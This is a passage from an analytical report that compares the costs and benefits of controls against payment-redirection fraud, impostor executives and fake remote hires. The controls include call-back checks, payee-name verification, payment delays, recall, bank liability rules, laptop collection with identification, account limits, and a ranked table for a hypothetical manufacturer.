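Many firms require one person to enter a payment and another to approve it, ideally in the bank's own system so that nobody can skip the step. If each person, judging alone, would miss one fraud in ten, two independent people would miss one in 100. But if the approver trusts the first person 80% of the time, the pair would miss about eight in 100, hardly better than one person alone.

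An impostor can encourage that trust, and *Synthetic Trust Attacks* lists references to the approval chain among the cues that make a false request credible. The approver should therefore see evidence of the call-back, such as who answered and on which number, instead of rereading the same email. At five minutes for each of the 60 changes, this check costs $200 a year.

If the firm waits two working days before making the first payment to a new account, the real supplier or a returning colleague has time to notice something odd. The attacker also has to keep a money mule and an account ready during the wait. The firm can plan around the delay, since most invoices allow weeks for payment. Even if the delay made every payment two days late, it would cost suppliers about $395 a year in total on 60 payments of $15,000, at 8% annual interest.

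There is little direct evidence on delays alone. One British payment firm quoted in Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) introduced a way to hold risky payments, along with better fraud models, clearer warnings and closer monitoring of incoming money. Its losses were about half its own forecast, but the effect of the holds can't be separated from that of the other measures.

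### Does the name match the account?

A payee-name check compares the name the payer typed with the name on the receiving account before any money moves. For transfers in euros, the payer's bank asks the payee's bank whether the names match, and the answer is "match", "close match", "no match" or "verification not possible", according to Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025). In a close match, the payer also sees the real name. Banks have to provide the service at no extra charge. By April 2026 the scheme had 2,768 payment providers, according to European Payments Council's *EPC update on payment schemes and VOP deployment* (2026).

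Checking that the name on a bank account matches the payee's name targets the attacker's scarcest resource, a suitable account. Someone impersonating a supplier needs an account in the supplier's name, but an ordinary money mule's account is in the mule's own name.

Britain has the longest useful record. Its six largest banking groups had to introduce the check by June 2020, according to *Confirmation of Payee*, an account by the payments operator Pay.UK. It reports a 53% fall in the rate of claims to recover payments, but that mostly concerns honest mistakes. For fraud, UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) provides two useful series for business accounts:

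| Losses from business accounts | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice and mandate fraud | £43.6m | £36.8m | £34.5m | £35.0m | £32.3m | £28.0m |
| Chief executive fraud | £3.9m | £11.6m | £12.9m | £11.2m | £11.1m | £4.8m |

Invoice fraud, in which criminals redirect a genuine payment, fell by 36% in five years. Over the same period, BEC losses reported to the FBI rose by 63% in the United States, which had no nationwide name check. The two counts differ in coverage, and British banks improved other defences too, so the name check can't account for the whole difference.

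The second row suggests what the check misses. Losses to criminals posing as a chief executive tripled in 2021 and stayed high for three more years. The check protects a firm that already knows whom it means to pay, but here the impostor chooses the payee. The impostor can give the true name on the mule's account, and the bank will report a match. Losses fell by more than half in 2025, but there were only 171 business cases that year, so a few large frauds could account for most of the change.

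Dutch figures look even better. The chief executive of SurePay, which sells the check, told PYMNTS that customers had seen reported scams fall by 81%. Strategy&'s *IBAN-name check* describes a Dutch bank where invoice fraud fell significantly within the country while fraudulent payments shifted abroad. That shift should become harder now that the check covers the euro area, but criminals can still use accounts outside it. They can also open an account for a company whose name closely resembles the supplier's.

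False alarms are the main drawback. Chronicle.lu's *Verification of Payee System Successfully Implemented by Luxembourg Banks* gives early results in which 60% of transfers matched, 19% were a close match, 14% didn't match and 7% returned no answer. The banking association blamed trade names and abbreviations. At those rates, 24 of the manufacturer's 60 genuine changes would not return a clean match. Handling them at two minutes each would take only 48 minutes a year, but people who pay many suppliers may learn to ignore the warnings. Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* cites a survey in which 68% of Latvians had noticed the check, and half of those said that such services had helped prevent incorrect transfers. The survey didn't separate fraud from typing errors.

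### Getting the money back

If every check fails, the firm can ask its bank to recall the transfer and ask the authorities to get the receiving bank to freeze the money. Banks froze 58% of the money in the FBI's 2025 cases, which included $507 million from 3,574 domestic cases and $172 million from 326 international ones. The rate ranged from 31% to 100% across critical infrastructure sectors, though some sectors probably had few cases.

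Even if all the money the banks froze had come from BEC, it would have equalled only 22% of reported BEC losses. British banks did even worse, recovering 16% of the value of scam claims that qualified for a refund, according to Frontier Economics. They got some or all of the money back in only 28% of claims. Those payments arrive almost instantly, and many victims take days to realise what has happened.

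Knowing whom to contact can matter as much as speed. In August 2025, home buyers wired more than $449,000 to someone posing as their lawyers. The buyers told their bank, and the real lawyers repeatedly tried and failed to reach the receiving bank. When the FBI asked the receiving bank to freeze the account, the whole sum was still there. A firm can write down its bank's fraud number and the FBI's reporting address in advance, which takes less than an hour. Attackers can respond by moving the money faster or splitting it among more accounts, but both use up more money mules.

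### Making banks share the loss

A company can check its suppliers, but only the receiving bank can see that an account opened last month has suddenly received $100,000. Until October 2024, a receiving bank in Britain often lost nothing by hosting an account used to move stolen money. To give banks a reason to look for such accounts, Britain now requires them to refund eligible victims of payment scams up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half.

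Frontier Economics evaluated the policy for Britain's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) and found that the value of scam payments sent through the main instant payment system was 21%, or £73 million a year, lower than in 2023. Banks spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration. They reported monitoring incoming payments much more, and the PSR says they now refund 97% of eligible claims.

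The gain is less certain than it looks from these figures. The rules applied to every bank at once, so there was no comparison group. The largest falls were at firms with the highest previous fraud rates, which is consistent with liability working, but firms tend to improve after an unusually bad year anyway. Losses on international payments, which the policy doesn't cover, rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. If the policy caused all of that rise, it reduced total fraud by only £34 million, less than the banks spent. But Frontier Economics argues that fraud would have grown without the policy, partly because of AI.

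Most companies can't rely on these refunds. The policy covers individuals, charities and microenterprises (fewer than ten staff), so a British company like the manufacturer would not qualify. According to UK Finance, individuals got back 71% of their losses to invoice fraud in 2025, while businesses got back 38%. Businesses deceived by a false chief executive got back 23%.

There is a reasonable case for treating larger firms differently, because a firm that can prevent most frauds for $600 a year would have less reason to make the calls if its bank refunded every loss. But the receiving bank can take precautions that the firm can't, and making that bank liable for half the loss would give both of them a reason to act.

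### Hiring someone you have met

*V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026), a catalogue of harms from synthetic voices, notes that faked voices in job interviews are used alongside stolen identities in background checks. Meeting the recruit in person lets the employer compare the face with the document. An overseas impostor then needs a local stand-in who will appear under a false name, which costs money and exposes someone to arrest. One meeting gives limited protection, however, because the overseas worker could later use software to show the stand-in's face on video calls. Requiring a few working days on site would be better, since the stand-in would have to do the job.

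Controlling the laptop is a cheaper defence, because the North Korean schemes depended on helpers to host it. A firm can require recruits to collect the laptop in person, with identification, from an office or courier depot, and can refuse last-minute changes of address. A helper can still collect one laptop under a false name, but collecting dozens would be risky. The firm can also look for remote-control software and for several company computers connecting from the same home.

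Suppose the manufacturer hires ten remote staff a year and spends $500 on a day's travel and identity checks for each, or $5,000 a year. If an impostor costs $100,000 and the meeting always catches them, the checks pay for themselves when at least one hire in 200 is an impostor. Nobody knows the true rate. Requiring new hires to show identification when they collect their laptops might cost $30 per person, or $300 a year, and would pay for itself at a much lower rate.

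New staff also rarely need access to everything in their first months. The FBI observed North Korean IT workers copying sensitive data from employers' networks, and a recruit who can open only one project's files can't copy the rest. Attackers may wait until they have earned more access, but each theft then takes a worker longer.

### Limiting what one account can do

Limiting what each account can do reduces what an impostor gains after getting in, while the other controls are all meant to keep the impostor out. These limits work equally well against a dishonest employee.

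At Arup, one employee sent $25.6 million to five accounts in a week. If the banking system had required a director's approval for him to send new payees more than $1 million a week, the loss would have been at most $1 million. Under the earlier assumptions about mules and cryptocurrency, the attackers would have kept about $765,000 instead of $19.6 million. At $20,000 per attempt, they would need one success in 38 attempts to break even, instead of one in 980. The limit has to apply to the weekly total, because a generous limit on each transfer would have allowed all 15.

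The same principle applies to computer systems. The FBI advises firms to give accounts only the privileges they need, audit administrators' accounts and divide the network into segments, so that an intruder in one part can't reach the rest. Microsoft has removed public access from more than 732,000 resources and shut down 1.4 million unused apps. A smaller firm will have far fewer of both, and Microsoft offers basic security settings for its office software at no extra cost.

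Limits on access take up staff time, because people have to ask for access when their work changes. At $40 an hour, sixty hours a year would cost the manufacturer $2,400. Attackers respond by looking for people with broader access, as the Clorox intruders did when they moved from an ordinary employee to one in IT security. Strict sign-in and reset rules therefore matter most for the few people with broad access.

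### Ranking the defences

The table applies the yardstick to each control separately. The costs come from the examples above, but the shares of losses stopped are guesses, and only those for payee-name checks and recall draw on evidence. The rate used for fraudulent hires, one impostor per 500 remote hires, is an assumption.

| Control | Yearly cost | Expected loss it addresses | Assumed share stopped | Net benefit |
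|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on accounts | $2,400 | $20,000 | 50% | $7,600 |
| Passkeys on existing devices | $1,600 | $20,000 | 30% | $4,400 |
| Call-back checks, including false requests | $850 | $6,150 | 80% | $4,070 |
| Payee-name checks | $30 | $6,150 | 40% | $2,430 |
| Stricter help-desk resets | $2,000 | $20,000 | 20% | $2,000 |
| Prompt recall | $40 | $6,150 | 22% | $1,310 |
| Two-day delay | $395 | $6,150 | 25% | $1,140 |
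| Second approver | $200 | $6,150 | 20% | $1,030 |
| Laptop collection with identification | $300 | $2,000 | 50% | $700 |
| Meeting every remote hire | $5,000 | $2,000 | 80% | −$3,400 |

The top two places in the ranking depend on the assumed 1% chance of ransomware. If the chance were 0.25%, limits on accounts would barely cover their cost, passkeys would lose $100 a year, not counting any savings from fewer help-desk tickets, and call-back checks would rank first.

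The benefits also overlap, so the firm can't add them up. After call-back checks stop 80% of payment fraud, only $1,230 of expected loss remains. Payee-name checks would then save about $490, still far more than they cost. A second approver who stops 20% of the remaining $740 or so would save about $150, less than the $200 it costs. The manufacturer should therefore reserve second approvals and delays for its largest payments, where a single mistake could threaten the firm. Passkeys and reset rules, however, are each worth more if the firm has the other.

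A firm's net benefit also leaves out the effects on everyone else. Co-op members whose personal details the attackers copied had no say in how the help desk checked callers, and an outsourced help desk may save money by checking less. Banks pay to run the name check, but most of the losses it prevents would have fallen on their customers. When the people who would benefit don't control the spending, a contract or a regulator has to give the firm a reason to spend. Britain's Payment Systems Regulator fined Bank of Ireland UK in February 2026 for introducing its name check late, according to the regulator's *Fraud victims get £243 million back*.

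The cheapest controls suit small firms well. A business with eight staff and ten changes of bank details a year would spend $100 on call-backs, and the owner could approve large payments from a phone. The business has no help desk to deceive, and its staff know each other's voices. Its weak point is that one bookkeeper may handle the whole process, so the owner has to ask which number the bookkeeper rang before approving a payment.
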